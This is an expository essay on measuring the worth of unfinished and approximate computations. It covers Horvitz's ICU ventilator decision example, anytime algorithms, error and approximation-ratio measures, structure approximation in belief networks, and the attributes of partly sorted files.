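# Measuring the worth of approximate and unfinished computations

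## Acting on an unfinished computation

Many computations give usable partial results when they stop early, such as the first few digits of a number, a partly sorted list, or a range that must contain some probability. The value of these results is a question for both computer science and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It matters to any person or program that must act before the calculation is finished. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying this question in the late 1980s, and much of the vocabulary comes from a Stanford dissertation by Horvitz (1990), *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*.

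### A decision that cannot wait

One of the dissertation's main examples is a 79-year-old woman in an intensive-care unit who suddenly has trouble breathing. Her condition may be stable, or she may be heading into respiratory failure, which can kill her. The staff must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Her airway may become fatally blocked while they insert the tube, and a patient of her age may take a long time to come off the machine, with a high risk of dying from a complication such as pneumonia in the meantime. If she is going into respiratory failure and they don't ventilate her, her blood gas levels will become abnormal and she will face a high risk of cardiac arrest.

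Decision theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an action. The action's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and the rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) gives the example of an action that leads to a state of utility 5 with probability 0.1 and to a state of utility 7 with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8.

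For the woman in intensive care there are two actions and two possible conditions, so four outcomes. Horvitz supposes that an expert clinician has given them these utilities:

| | She is failing | She is not failing |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Do not ventilate | 0.05 | 1.0 |

On this scale, a utility of 0.4 means that the person judging would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of going on as if the crisis had never happened and a 60 percent chance of instant, painless death.

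Whether the staff should ventilate her now depends on the probability that she is failing. If that probability is, for illustration, 0.3, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61, and not ventilating has 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.715, so they should leave her off the machine. If it is 0.6, the expected utilities are 0.52 for ventilating and 0.43 for not ventilating, so they should ventilate.

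In the example, an algorithm computes the probability from a belief network, a diagram of variables (symptoms, diseases, test readings) joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Once the staff enter their observations, the algorithm can compute the probability of any other variable in the diagram. The network in this case, ALARM, has 37 variables. The computation takes time, and a failing patient gets worse while it runs.

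### Why the exact answer may be out of reach

Horvitz's earlier paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), defines a resource as any costly commodity that inference requires, with time and memory as the two standard cases. Memory counts as costly because whatever one procedure occupies is unavailable to the others. Time is usually more pressing, and most of the theory concerns it.

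A faster machine can't always cure the shortage either. In 1987 Gregory Cooper showed that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, and he published the result in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990). No known method handles every such network without the running time exploding as the network grows, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The explosion comes from the number of possible combinations of values. Thirty-seven yes-or-no variables can combine in about 137 billion ways, and ten more variables multiply that figure by about a thousand.

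Good algorithms avoid listing all the combinations, and they are quick for some networks. They can be slow when more than one route connects the same two variables, and Horvitz points out that medicine often needs such networks. The result concerns the worst case, so it removes the hope of a guarantee that covers every network, but it does not show that any particular patient's network will be slow. A network of 37 variables is also much easier for present computers to handle than it was for those of 1990.

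Approximating the answer does not restore the guarantee either. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists approximate inference as also NP-hard, citing a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby. Someone with only a minute may have to take whatever result the computation has produced by then and decide how far to rely on it.

Another, milder reason for stopping early is that computing the best answer may be possible but not worth the resources it takes. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) describes domains where this is the case.

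### Exact answers and partial results

Horvitz has a compact notation for all this. A problem instance, I, is the particular question to be solved, such as "what is the probability that this patient is failing, in view of these observations?" The exact answer, φ(I), is what the computation would return with enough resources. A strategy S is a method of computing. It starts from an initial state of information about the answer, π°(I), spends a quantity r of some resource, and arrives at a new state of information, π(I):

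S[π°(I), r] → π(I)

This π(I) is the partial result. Many methods can continue from it, using more computation to turn it into a better π′(I).

The notation deliberately leaves open what form a partial result takes. When the task is to sort a file of records, the problem instance is the shuffled file, and a partial result is the order of the records when the sorting stops. For the woman in intensive care, the partial result may be a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure. Protos, the program that Horvitz built to test his ideas, used such bounds. In one run on a ventilator decision, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended an action, although the bounds had not yet met. When Horvitz made the same case less urgent, it ran for 42 seconds.

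The exact answer, φ(I), is the probability that the network would give after a complete calculation. It is exact only relative to the model, so if the people who built the network misjudged how a symptom relates to a disease, φ(I) will include their error. The distance between a partial result and φ(I) therefore measures the effect of leaving the calculation unfinished. Running the calculation longer can reduce that distance, but it won't improve how well the model fits the patient.

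### The all-or-nothing convention

Much of theoretical computer science makes no use of partial results. The standard question about an algorithm is how long it takes to finish in the worst case. According to Horvitz, this question implicitly assigns full value to a finished computation and none to an unfinished one.

He grants that the rule made the theory simpler, but objects to what it leaves out. A method interrupted halfway with a nearly correct answer gets the same score as one interrupted with nothing. An hour's delay counts the same in a hospital as in a library, provided the answer arrives. And researchers have little reason to look for methods whose intermediate states are useful, since that usefulness doesn't count in the theory.

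Computer scientists had already studied approximation, including methods that guarantee a result within a set error of the best one. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, call this a "small concession to reality". They consider a robot that must recognize objects on a conveyor belt and deal with each before it reaches the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals, so the time available for each object varies. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but even a correct classification is worthless once the object has gone.

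For such tasks Dean and Boddy proposed anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment and still give some answer. The answers improve in a well-behaved way as the time increases. Suspending and resuming the algorithm should also take little overhead, so that a processor can divide its attention among several objects. Similar methods already existed in numerical analysis, where many procedures start from a rough value and refine it repeatedly. Horvitz uses the term flexible computation for much the same idea. He asks that the result improve steadily with the resources used, without large jumps, and that it eventually reach the exact answer.

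The advantage is largest when nobody knows how much time there will be. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 100 seconds, and a conventional program produces an answer worth 1 after 80 seconds and nothing before then. The deadline falls after the 80th second with probability 0.2, so the program's expected worth is 0.2. Suppose the program also produces a rough answer worth 0.6 after 30 seconds. The deadline falls between the 30th and 80th seconds with probability 0.5, so the rough answer adds 0.3 and raises the expected worth to 0.5. Horvitz proves more generally that, all else being equal, adding an intermediate result of intermediate value raises expected utility whenever the deadline has some chance of falling in the gap that the new result fills.

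All else is often not equal, as he says himself, because producing usable intermediate results tends to slow a program down. If the changed program needed 90 seconds to finish, it would still do better under the uncertain deadline (0.46 against 0.2), but anyone sure of having 85 seconds should prefer the old one. Dean and Boddy likewise find that all-or-nothing procedures do well when the available time hardly varies, the procedure suits that time, and few other events need attention. The convention therefore fairly describes some circumstances but should not be applied to all of them.

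### Worth in use and the cost of computing

Once an unfinished result can have some value, one has to say what the value consists of. Horvitz divides it in two. The object-level utility, uₒ, is the worth of the result in use, leaving aside what it took to get it. The inference-related cost, uᵢ, is what the computing itself costs, chiefly through delay. The total, which he calls the comprehensive utility u꜀, is the difference:

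u꜀(π(I), r) = uₒ(π(I)) − uᵢ(r)

A better result can thus have a lower total. Suppose, again for illustration, that a program has a result worth 0.80 after 20 seconds and the delay subtracts 0.05, leaving a total of 0.75. If the result is worth 0.90 after a minute but the delay subtracts 0.20, the total is 0.70, and the program should have stopped earlier. The idea of counting the time and effort spent on reasoning was not new. Herbert Simon had argued in 1955 that theories of choice should allow for limited powers of reasoning, and the statistician I. J. Good had distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of inference from rationality that takes them into account.

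Horvitz uses "urgency" for situations in which the loss from delay grows with every moment. Under a pure deadline, delay causes no loss until a certain point, after which further computing is useless or incurs a fixed penalty.

Horvitz explicitly assumes that the two terms are separable, so that one can be subtracted from the other. This assumption does not hold well in his own medical example. There, the utility of ventilating the patient if she is failing falls over time from 0.4 towards 0.05, the value of not treating her at all, while the other three utilities stay the same. A delay therefore does harm only if she is failing. If the probability of failure is 0.6 and the wait has lowered the 0.4 to 0.3, the expected utility of ventilating her drops from 0.52 to 0.46. If the probability is 0.3 and the staff would leave her off the ventilator both before and after the wait, the same delay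 does not lower the expected utility. The loss from a minute's delay thus depends on the patient's condition and on what the staff will do, as well as on when the delay occurs. For the medical case, Horvitz makes the utilities of the outcomes depend directly on time.

Even so, it is useful to separate the value of a result from the time and effort spent computing it. Doyle argues that the utility of any conclusion depends on such things as what the question was, how someone will use the answer and how reliable it is. The difficulty of deriving the answer changes none of these, so a result is no more useful because it took longer to compute.

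### Two ways to compare partial results

By what measure, then, is one partial result better than another?

One possibility is to measure how close π(I) is to φ(I) using only the answer itself, for example by the size of the numerical error or the number of correct digits. Horvitz calls this kind of distance context-independent. His example is a Taylor series, which calculates a quantity by adding up a long run of terms and can be cut off at any term. The remaining error is the same regardless of who wants the number or why.

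The other possibility is to measure the utility loss, the utility of having the exact answer minus the utility of having the partial one:

uₒ(φ(I)) − uₒ(π(I))

Horvitz calls this loss the "most meaningful distance" between partial results. Both of its terms are object-level utilities, so it doesn't include the resources used in computing. Calculating it requires knowing which decision the result will serve and what is at stake in that decision.

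Suppose a complete calculation would put the woman's probability of respiratory failure at 0.30, but the program, stopped early, has put it at 0.40. On the first measure, the error is 0.10. On the second, the error is how much worse her expected outcome is because the staff acted on 0.40 instead of 0.30.

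## Measures that ignore the use: error, precision and approximation ratios

The absolute error is the size of the difference between the partial result and the exact answer, |π(I) − φ(I)|, which here is |0.40 − 0.30| = 0.10. Dividing it by the size of the exact answer gives the relative error, here 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 percent. If the staff had asked instead for the probability that the woman is *not* failing, the same unfinished calculation would have given 0.60 in place of the exact 0.70. The absolute error would still be 0.10, but the relative error would be only about 14 percent, even though the calculation and the patient are the same.

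Relative error is convenient when quantities differ greatly in size, since an error of one metre is large for a room's length but trivial for a road's. But relative error depends on where the scale has its zero, as the two versions of the medical question show. Approximation ratios have the same problem in a more serious form.

### Terms, digits and bounds

The Taylor series that Horvitz uses as his example of a context-independent distance makes a good test case. The number e, the base of natural logarithms, is about 2.71828. It is the sum of 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + …, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Cutting the series off at three successive points gives:

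| Last term added | Partial result | Absolute error | Relative error | Leading digits shared with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3! | 2.66667 | 0.052 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 1/4! | 2.70833 | 0.010 | 0.37% | 2 |
| 1/5! | 2.71667 | 0.0016 | 0.059% | 3 |

With each additional correct digit, the relative error falls roughly tenfold. But counting matching digits is only a rough guide, since 1.9999 and 2.0000 differ by only 0.0001 yet have no digit in common.

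The errors in the table come from comparing each result with the known value of e. Someone who has to stop early usually has no such value, but can often still put a limit on the error. After the term 1/n!, each omitted term is less than 1/n of the one before it, so the omitted terms add up to less than 1/(n × n!). This limit can be calculated before adding any terms. For n = 5 it is 1/600, or 0.00167, slightly above the true error of 0.00162.

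### A wrong answer that nearly fits

A result can also come close to satisfying the conditions of a problem while lying far from the answer. Take these two equations:

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. The candidate x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001, so it looks almost perfect when checked by substitution, even though both values are wrong by 1.

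Numerical analysts call the distance from the exact answer the forward error. The backward error is the smallest change to the problem that would make the candidate an exact answer. In this example, the backward error is at most 0.0001, because replacing 2.0001 with 2 makes (2, 0) the exact solution. The two errors differ so much because the equations describe two nearly parallel lines, and a tiny shift in one line moves their crossing point a long way.

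The two kinds of error can rank candidates in opposite orders. The pair (1.1, 1.1) is 0.1 away from the solution in each number, ten times closer than (2, 0), but it misses both equations by about 0.2, which is more than (2, 0) does.

Which error matters depends partly on where the problem came from. If 2.0001 is a measurement accurate to three decimal places, then (2, 0) exactly solves a problem that matches the stated one to within measurement error, and there is little point in computing further. If the figures are exact and somebody needs x, the candidate's value for x is off by a factor of two.

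### Approximation ratios

Many computations look for the best of many possible solutions, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. Stopping early or using a quick method tends to give a usable solution that is worse than the best one. The usual measure of its quality is the approximation ratio, which Arora, in a lecture printed in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), defines as a guarantee. For minimization problems, an algorithm has ratio α if, on every instance, it finds a solution whose value is at most α times the optimum. For maximization problems, α is at most 1 and the solution's value must be at least α times the optimum.

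*Automating the Search for Small Hard Examples to Approximation Algorithms* (2025) writes the same idea, for a minimization problem, as a worst case over all inputs x of a given size:

α(A) = sup over x of [ cost of A's solution for x ÷ lowest possible cost for x ]

Here "sup" is the least number that the ratio never exceeds. The paper uses the term "hard example set" for the inputs on which the algorithm does as badly as its ratio allows. A ratio of 2 therefore describes an algorithm at its worst. The result on a particular input may be much better, but one cannot tell from the ratio alone.

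Arora asks how anyone can guarantee that a solution is close to the optimum when the optimum is too hard to compute. One way is to find an easily computed quantity that the optimum can't fall below. For example, a building may need guards at its corridor junctions, as few as possible, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Computer scientists call a set of junctions that meets this requirement a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. A simple method is to pick any corridor with no guard at either end, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has a guard. The picked corridors never share a junction, so every possible arrangement needs at least one guard for each of them. The method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum, even when the minimum is unknown.

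### One solution with two scores

Suppose the building has 49 junctions on its west side and 51 on its east side, with a corridor from every western junction to every eastern one. The arrangement with the fewest guards puts one at each of the 49 western junctions. The simple method picks 49 corridors and posts 98 guards, so its ratio on this building is exactly 2.

That leaves two junctions unguarded, and no corridor connects them. A set of junctions with no corridor between any two of them is called an independent set, and finding the largest one is another standard problem. In any graph, the junctions left out of a vertex cover form an independent set, and the reverse also holds, so the same computation solves both problems. In this building the largest independent set is the whole east side, with 51 junctions, and the method's has only 2. The same solution that gives a cover within a factor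 of two of the smallest therefore gives an independent set less than 4 percent the size of the largest.

Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, treat this pair of problems as evidence against the standard ratio. The method guarantees a ratio of 2 for vertex cover, while its ratio for independent set tends to 0. They also cite a 1992 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any constant ratio for independent set unless P = NP. P = NP is the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists believe it is false. So by the standard ratio, vertex cover is fairly easy to approximate and independent set is hopeless, though each problem is a rewording of the other.

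Their alternative, the differential ratio, locates a solution within the whole range from worst to best. If ω is the value of the worst permitted solution, β that of the best and λ that of the solution found, the ratio is

δ = |ω − λ| / |ω − β|

δ is 0 for the worst solution and 1 for the best, and it is undefined when all solutions are equally good. The worst vertex cover in the building is all 100 junctions, so δ = (100 − 98) / (100 − 49) = 2/51. The worst independent set is the empty one, so δ = (2 − 0) / (51 − 0) = 2/51. The two agree because restating the vertex cover problem as an independent set problem replaces each value v with 100 − v. Multiplying all the values by a constant and adding another does not change δ, because the added constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division.

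The low score also seems fair, because the method's result is hardly better than posting a guard at every junction, which takes no computing and has a standard ratio of 100/49, or 2.04.

Numerical optimization has a similar pair of measures. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) distinguishes a shortfall expressed as a fraction of the maximum value from one expressed as a fraction of the range between the minimum and maximum. If the worst possible solution is worth 900 and the best is worth 1,000, a solution worth 910 is 9 percent short by the first measure and 90 percent short by the second.

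Zemel (1981) had already argued for this kind of invariance in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*. Zero-one programming covers problems built from yes-or-no choices, such as whether to post a guard at each junction. Zemel criticized the usual percentage error and set out properties that a proper measure should have. As Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarize them in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the measure should get smaller as solutions get better, be 0 for an optimal solution, and be the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent instances. Percentage error and the standard ratio both fail the last requirement. Zemel showed that suitable measures exist for every class of zero-one problems and are unique up to monotone transformations, meaning changes that preserve order, so the properties don't determine how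 far apart two solutions should score.

Gutin and his co-authors use another measure that meets the requirements. It is based on the domination ratio, the share of all possible solutions that are no better than the one found. In their example, five cities allow twelve round trips, of lengths 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14, and a method finds the trip of length 7. Eight of the twelve trips, including that one, are no shorter, so the domination ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. The differential ratio is (14 − 7) / (14 − 4), or 0.70. Lengthening the two worst trips from 14 to 100 would raise the differential ratio to 0.97 and leave the domination ratio unchanged. It seems odd for a result to score better because solutions nobody would choose have become worse. The differential ratio also depends on the worst solution, which can be as hard to find as the best.

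Domination can also give surprising results. Gutin and colleagues report that for any number of cities there are cases in which the greedy method finds the single worst tour. They call the standard ratio very useful for many methods, but they doubt that any one number can capture a method's quality. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986), which considers where to place plants or bank accounts, similarly warns that even a plausible reference value can lead to disputable conclusions.

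I think invariance is the right requirement for a measure that is meant to ignore the use, but an invariant measure can leave out information that a particular use needs. If every guard draws the same salary, 98 guards cost twice as much as 49, and the standard ratio is also 2. It matches the cost because zero guards means an empty payroll. The building's owner would learn much less about the bill from the differential ratio of 2/51. Utilities, by contrast, have no natural zero, so a ratio of two utilities means little, while a ratio of two differences in utility does not depend on the scale.

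### Close in value, different in content

All these ratios compare only the values of solutions, not their contents. Suppose a road links each pair of five cities. Five of the roads form a ring and are 100 km long each, while the other five cut across the ring and are 101 km long each. The shortest round trip that visits every city follows the ring and is 500 km long. A round trip that uses only the crossing roads also visits every city and is 505 km long. It is only 1 percent longer than the shortest trip, but the two have no roads in common.

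Campion, Mastroeni and Urban define the difference precisely in *Relating Distances and Abstractions*. Writing about the analysis of computer programs, they count anything within a chosen distance ε of an object as an approximation of it. A distance is a metric if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, is never made shorter by going through a third object, and is zero only between an object and itself. A pseudo-metric drops the last condition, so two different objects can be at distance zero. If the distance between sets of numbers is the difference in how many elements they have, then {0, 1, 4} and {5, 6, 8, 10} are only 1 apart, although they share no element. The difference in length between round trips is also a pseudo-metric, since two different trips can be equally long.

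One measure of the resemblance between two solutions is the Hamming distance, the number of elements in which they differ. *Approximating solution structure of the Weighted Sentence Alignment problem* (2014) credits Hamilton, Müller, van Rooij and Wareham with the term "structure approximation" for this kind of closeness, and traces their interest in it to cognitive psychology. A psychologist who wants to predict what someone will conclude gains little from a different conclusion that is nearly as good.

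Kwisthout's *Structure Approximation of Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* applies the idea to belief networks. Given some observations, the most probable explanation is the combination of values for the remaining variables that has the highest joint probability. In his example, a variable V depends on n yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be true or false. V is certain to be true if all n are true, has probability 1 − ε of being true if all n are false, and can't be true otherwise. Given that V is true, the best explanation is "all true" and the runner-up is "all false". With n = 20 and ε = 0.01, the runner-up is 99 percent as probable as the best but wrong about all 20 variables, while an explanation that gets 19 of them right has probability zero.

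It is hard to find an explanation that is guaranteed to be close to the most probable one, whether in probability or in resemblance. Kwisthout cites proofs that it is NP-hard to get within a fixed ratio of the highest probability, or even to find an explanation whose probability isn't zero. Random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no variables right on average, and he shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better result on every network unless P = NP.

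Kwisthout also proves that, on the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably give the correct value of even one variable of its own choosing. He starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and builds a network in which each variable of the formula can be true, false or a third value, #. He sets the probabilities so that the best explanation gives all of these variables the value # if the formula can't be satisfied, and none of them if it can. Knowing one variable's value in the best explanation would therefore show whether the formula can be satisfied. This is consistent with the success of random guessing, because a guesser gets some values right without knowing which.

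The theorem requires variables with at least three values, and it treats every wrong value as equally wrong. If the values have a natural order, such as small, normal and tall, a wrong value can count for less the closer it is to the correct one. Always choosing "normal" then guarantees an error of at most one step per variable. But Kwisthout shows that with five or more ordered values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total error smaller than the number of variables, again unless P = NP.

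According to *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018), finding an explanation that both ranks among the best few and resembles the best one is at least as hard as finding the best one.

These theorems concern guarantees over all networks, and the measures may still agree on the networks people use in practice. *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* (2024) compared three approximate methods by Hamming distance, ratio of probabilities and rank of the explanation found, and all three measures put the methods in the same order. This is some reassurance for anyone who has only one of the measures, but it is a single comparison of three methods.

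### Guarantees for unknown users

Someone who writes a routine for computing logarithms doesn't know whether it will be used in a bridge design or a video game, or how much an error would matter there. But they can state a maximum error, which every user can interpret in the same way and compare with that of another routine.

Such statements can also be combined. Zhu, Misailovic and colleagues (2012), in *Randomized Accuracy-Aware Program Transformations For Efficient Approximate Computations*, take a program whose parts each have several versions, some slower and more accurate than others, and work out which versions to use. They need an error limit for each version and a limit on how much each part can magnify errors in its input. A function has such a limit, α, if changing its input by δ never changes its output by more than αδ. For the sine function α is 1, so errors do not grow. In the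 pair of equations above, a change of 0.0001 moved the answer by 1, so α is at least 10,000. Zhu and colleagues calculate a limit on the expected error before the program runs, whereas earlier systems mostly estimated the loss of accuracy from trial runs, whose inputs may not resemble those the program receives later.

One of their examples calculates the area under a curve by averaging 10,000 values. With an allowed expected error of 0.05, their optimizer makes the program 1.71 times as fast by choosing at random between two settings on each run. The program uses a setting with an error of 0.024 about 61 percent of the time and a faster one with an error of 0.090 otherwise, so the average error is just under 0.05.

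Whether that is acceptable depends on who is using the result. If harm grows in proportion to the error, only the average matters. If an error above 0.06 would ruin the work, the program fails in about two runs out of five even though it meets its specification. The method takes the figure of 0.05 as an input, and whoever sets it has to know how much harm errors of different sizes would do.

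## Partial results with several qualities: the example of sorting

A partial result can have several kinds of fault at once, and a user may care about only some of them. Horvitz gives the example of sorting a library's file of borrowers with overdue books. If the computer can't finish sorting in time, one librarian may want the longest possible list of the worst offenders in exact order. Another may prefer a larger group of people whose books are at least some number of weeks late, in any order.

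### A space of attributes

Horvitz pictures the exact answer to a problem, together with all the approximations to it, as points in a space with several dimensions. Each dimension is an attribute, meaning a respect in which one result can be better than another. For the advice of a medical program, the attributes might include the accuracy of the recommendation and the clarity of the explanation. A partial result has a score on each attribute, v₁ to vₘ, and its object-level utility is a function of all these scores:

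uₒ(π(I)) = f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

No partial result scores higher than the exact answer on any of these qualities. Resources such as time and memory are listed separately because they are part of the inference-related cost.

A conventional error figure measures only how far a partial result is from the exact answer, as if all partial results lay on a single line through this space that ends at that answer. Two results with the same error therefore look equally good, even if they differ in every other respect.

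The attributes don't fit neatly into either kind of measure, context-independent or utility-based. A program can calculate how far a record is from its proper place without knowing what the file is for, but someone who does know has to decide whether that distance matters.

### Describing a half-sorted file

To sort a file is to put its records in order of some value, called the key, such as the number of days a book is overdue. Horvitz chose sorting as a teaching example because half-sorted files are easy to draw and inspect. He did not claim that it is a pressing problem, since computers sort quickly. He proposes these attributes for a file that is only partly sorted:

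- Partial order is the share of the file in which the keys rise as the positions do.
- Disarray is the average distance between the records' current positions and their final ones.
- Bounded disarray is an upper limit on that distance for any single record.
- Low-end completion is the length of the unbroken run of records, counted from the start of the file, that are already in their final positions. High-end completion is the same thing counted from the other end.

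He scales each attribute from 0 to 1, where 1 means a completely sorted file. A high score for disarray therefore means that the records are close to their sorted positions.

As an illustration, take two files of eight records with the keys 1 to 8:

File A: 1 2 3 4 8 7 6 5

File B: 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest displacement | 3 | 1 |
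| Records final, from the low end | 4 | 0 |
| Records final, from the high end | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbouring pairs in the right order | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| All pairs in the right order | 22 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The files are equally good if measured only by average displacement. The last two rows are both reasonable ways to measure "partial order", but they rank the files differently.

Someone who needs the first four records in exact order can take them from file A. File B is better for a program that reads the records one at a time, holds a few in memory, and passes on the smallest of those it holds. If no record is more than d places from its sorted position, such a program needs room for only d + 1 records to produce a sorted stream, which is two for B and four for A.

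The second librarian, who wants the right group of people in any order, could also use B. Its first four positions contain the right four records, although none is in its final place and the low-end completion is zero. None of the listed attributes measures this, so a list of several attributes can still omit the one a user needs.

### From several scores to one

To compare results that are better in different respects, Horvitz gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

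uₒ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

Suppose only low-end completion and bounded disarray matter. Counting from the low end, half of A's records are in their final places, so A scores 0.5 for completion, and B scores 0. In a file of eight records, none can be more than seven places from its final position, so a natural score for bounded disarray is 1 − d/7, where d is the largest displacement. A then scores 0.57 and B scores 0.86.

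| Weight on completion | Weight on bounded disarray | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

A ranks higher with equal weights, and B ranks higher with the second pair. The two files tie when completion has a weight of 4/11, or about 0.36. A user who is confident that this weight is below a third can therefore choose B without knowing its exact value.

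The weights are meaningful only in relation to the scales they apply to. Suppose the largest displacement in the original shuffled file was 4, and a bounded disarray of 4, instead of 7, scores 0. A's score for bounded disarray becomes 0.25 and B's becomes 0.75. With equal weights, the files now tie at 0.375, although neither the files nor the weights have changed.

### Comparisons that need no weights

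Sometimes one result is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one. Decision theorists then say that it dominates the other. Take a third file:

File C: 1 2 3 4 5 6 8 7

Its first six records are final, its largest displacement is 1 and its average displacement is 0.25. It dominates both A and B, so it ranks above them whatever positive weights the user chooses. This ranking holds even without adding up scores, provided that a higher score on one attribute makes the result more useful when the others are unchanged. Horvitz assumes this unless he says otherwise.

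Dominance does depend on having the right list of attributes. Compare C with a fourth file:

File D: 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 8

C and D are equal in partial order and in both kinds of displacement, and C is far better in low-end completion. If these are the only qualities measured, C dominates D. But D's last six records are in their final positions and C's last record is not, so C no longer dominates D when high-end completion is also measured. D is the better file for a librarian whose worst offenders have the highest keys.

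Dominance often doesn't determine which of two partial results is better, as with A and B. Each is better than the other in some respect, so the user has to say how much of one quality they would give up for more of another.

### Where the weights come from

The weights in Horvitz's sorting examples are illustrations. He says real ones could come from the methods decision analysts use to assess utilities. One method is to find results that a person considers equally good. If a librarian finds A and B equally useful, and the weighted sum describes her preferences, her weight on completion must be 4/11. An analyst can then test that figure by asking her to choose between another pair of files.

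Using a weighted sum assumes that a gain of 0.1 on an attribute is worth the same anywhere on the scale. This is false for the program that holds a few records in memory. If it has room for four records, it can produce a perfect stream from either A or B, so reducing the largest displacement from 3 to 1 gains nothing. If it has room for only two, it needs that reduction to produce a perfect stream.

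The sum also implies that the worth of a gain on one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Horvitz notes that anyone who accepts this model behaves as though the attributes were independent. Suppose a task requires both that the first four records be final and that every record be within one place of its final position. A fails the second condition and B fails the first, so both are worthless for the task, yet with equal weights the sum gives each about half the maximum score.

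This kind of independence concerns what people want, so it can hold even though the attributes don't vary independently in actual files. For example, once the first four of eight records are final, none of the others can be more than three places out, so the score for bounded disarray is at least 0.57. A user who gives weight to both attributes should check that she values them separately, since otherwise the sum will count some progress twice.

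### Sorting algorithms against a deadline

Different sorting algorithms improve different attributes of a partial result first. Horvitz (1988), in *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints*, argued that a program deciding how to compute should take this into account. For his dissertation he built Protos/Algo, a program that shuffles a file, runs a sorting algorithm on it and graphs the value of the intermediate results, using weights the user supplies.

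Two of the algorithms he compared are selectionsort and shellsort. Selectionsort finds the smallest record and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on. In an example from *CSC 150H*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, 7 5 2 4 becomes 2 5 7 4, then 2 4 7 5, and finally 2 4 5 7. Shellsort first compares records several places apart, then repeats the process with smaller gaps. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, this lets it correct several misplaced pairs at once.

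The reversed file 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 shows the difference. With a gap of four, shellsort makes four comparisons and produces 4 3 2 1 8 7 6 5. The average displacement falls from 4 to 2 and the largest from 7 to 3, but no record is in its final place. Selectionsort needs seven comparisons to find the smallest record, and its first swap gives 1 7 6 5 4 3 2 8. The first record is now in its final place, but the average displacement is 2.25 and the largest is 5.

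Horvitz found the same pattern in randomly shuffled files of 100 records. Shellsort was "striking" in how smoothly it reduced disarray and bounded disarray. Selectionsort was efficient at low-end completion, though it is much slower overall. His graphs run to 1,600 steps for shellsort and 5,000 for selectionsort. He reports that the shapes of the curves do not depend on file size.

He then compared the two algorithms by a weighted sum of low-end completion and disarray. With equal weights, selectionsort was worth more than shellsort for a period, so a user with a deadline in that period should prefer selectionsort, even though shellsort finishes much sooner. With weights of 0.7 on completion and 0.3 on disarray, the two were about equal at first, and shellsort was ahead after 400 steps.

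These results conflict with his own description of the algorithms. If selectionsort is the one that is good at low-end completion, giving completion more weight should help it, but in his graphs it loses its lead. Let c be selectionsort's lead over shellsort in completion at some moment in that stretch, and d its lead in the disarray score, with a negative number meaning that it is behind. The two graphs then require:

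0.5c + 0.5d > 0

0.7c + 0.3d ≤ 0

The first line means that d is greater than −c. Substituting this into the second line gives 0.4c < 0, so c must be negative and d positive. Selectionsort would then have to be behind on completion and ahead on disarray, the reverse of what Horvitz says in the text.

The argument assumes that both graphs show the same runs. He gives neither the file size nor the number of files for this comparison, so the graphs may come from different shuffles. He may also have swapped the weights in the first graph, since 0.3 on completion and 0.7 on disarray would remove the conflict. His claim that the better algorithm can depend on the user's weights is still sound, because files A and B show that weights can reverse a ranking. But these graphs are poor evidence about which weights favour which algorithm.

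Puschner and Burns (2000), in *Time-Constrained Sorting*, later studied the same kind of interruption in real-time systems, where programs must meet fixed time limits. A designer may give a task less time than its worst case needs, provided that most runs finish and the interrupted ones leave a usable result. Puschner and Burns used five metrics to judge the partial results of interrupted sorting algorithms.

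Horvitz also suggests combining algorithms. A program could run selectionsort for long enough to put the low end of the file in order, then sort the rest with shellsort. The best sequence of algorithms would depend on the user's preferences and on how harmful a delay would be.

### What an interrupted algorithm reports

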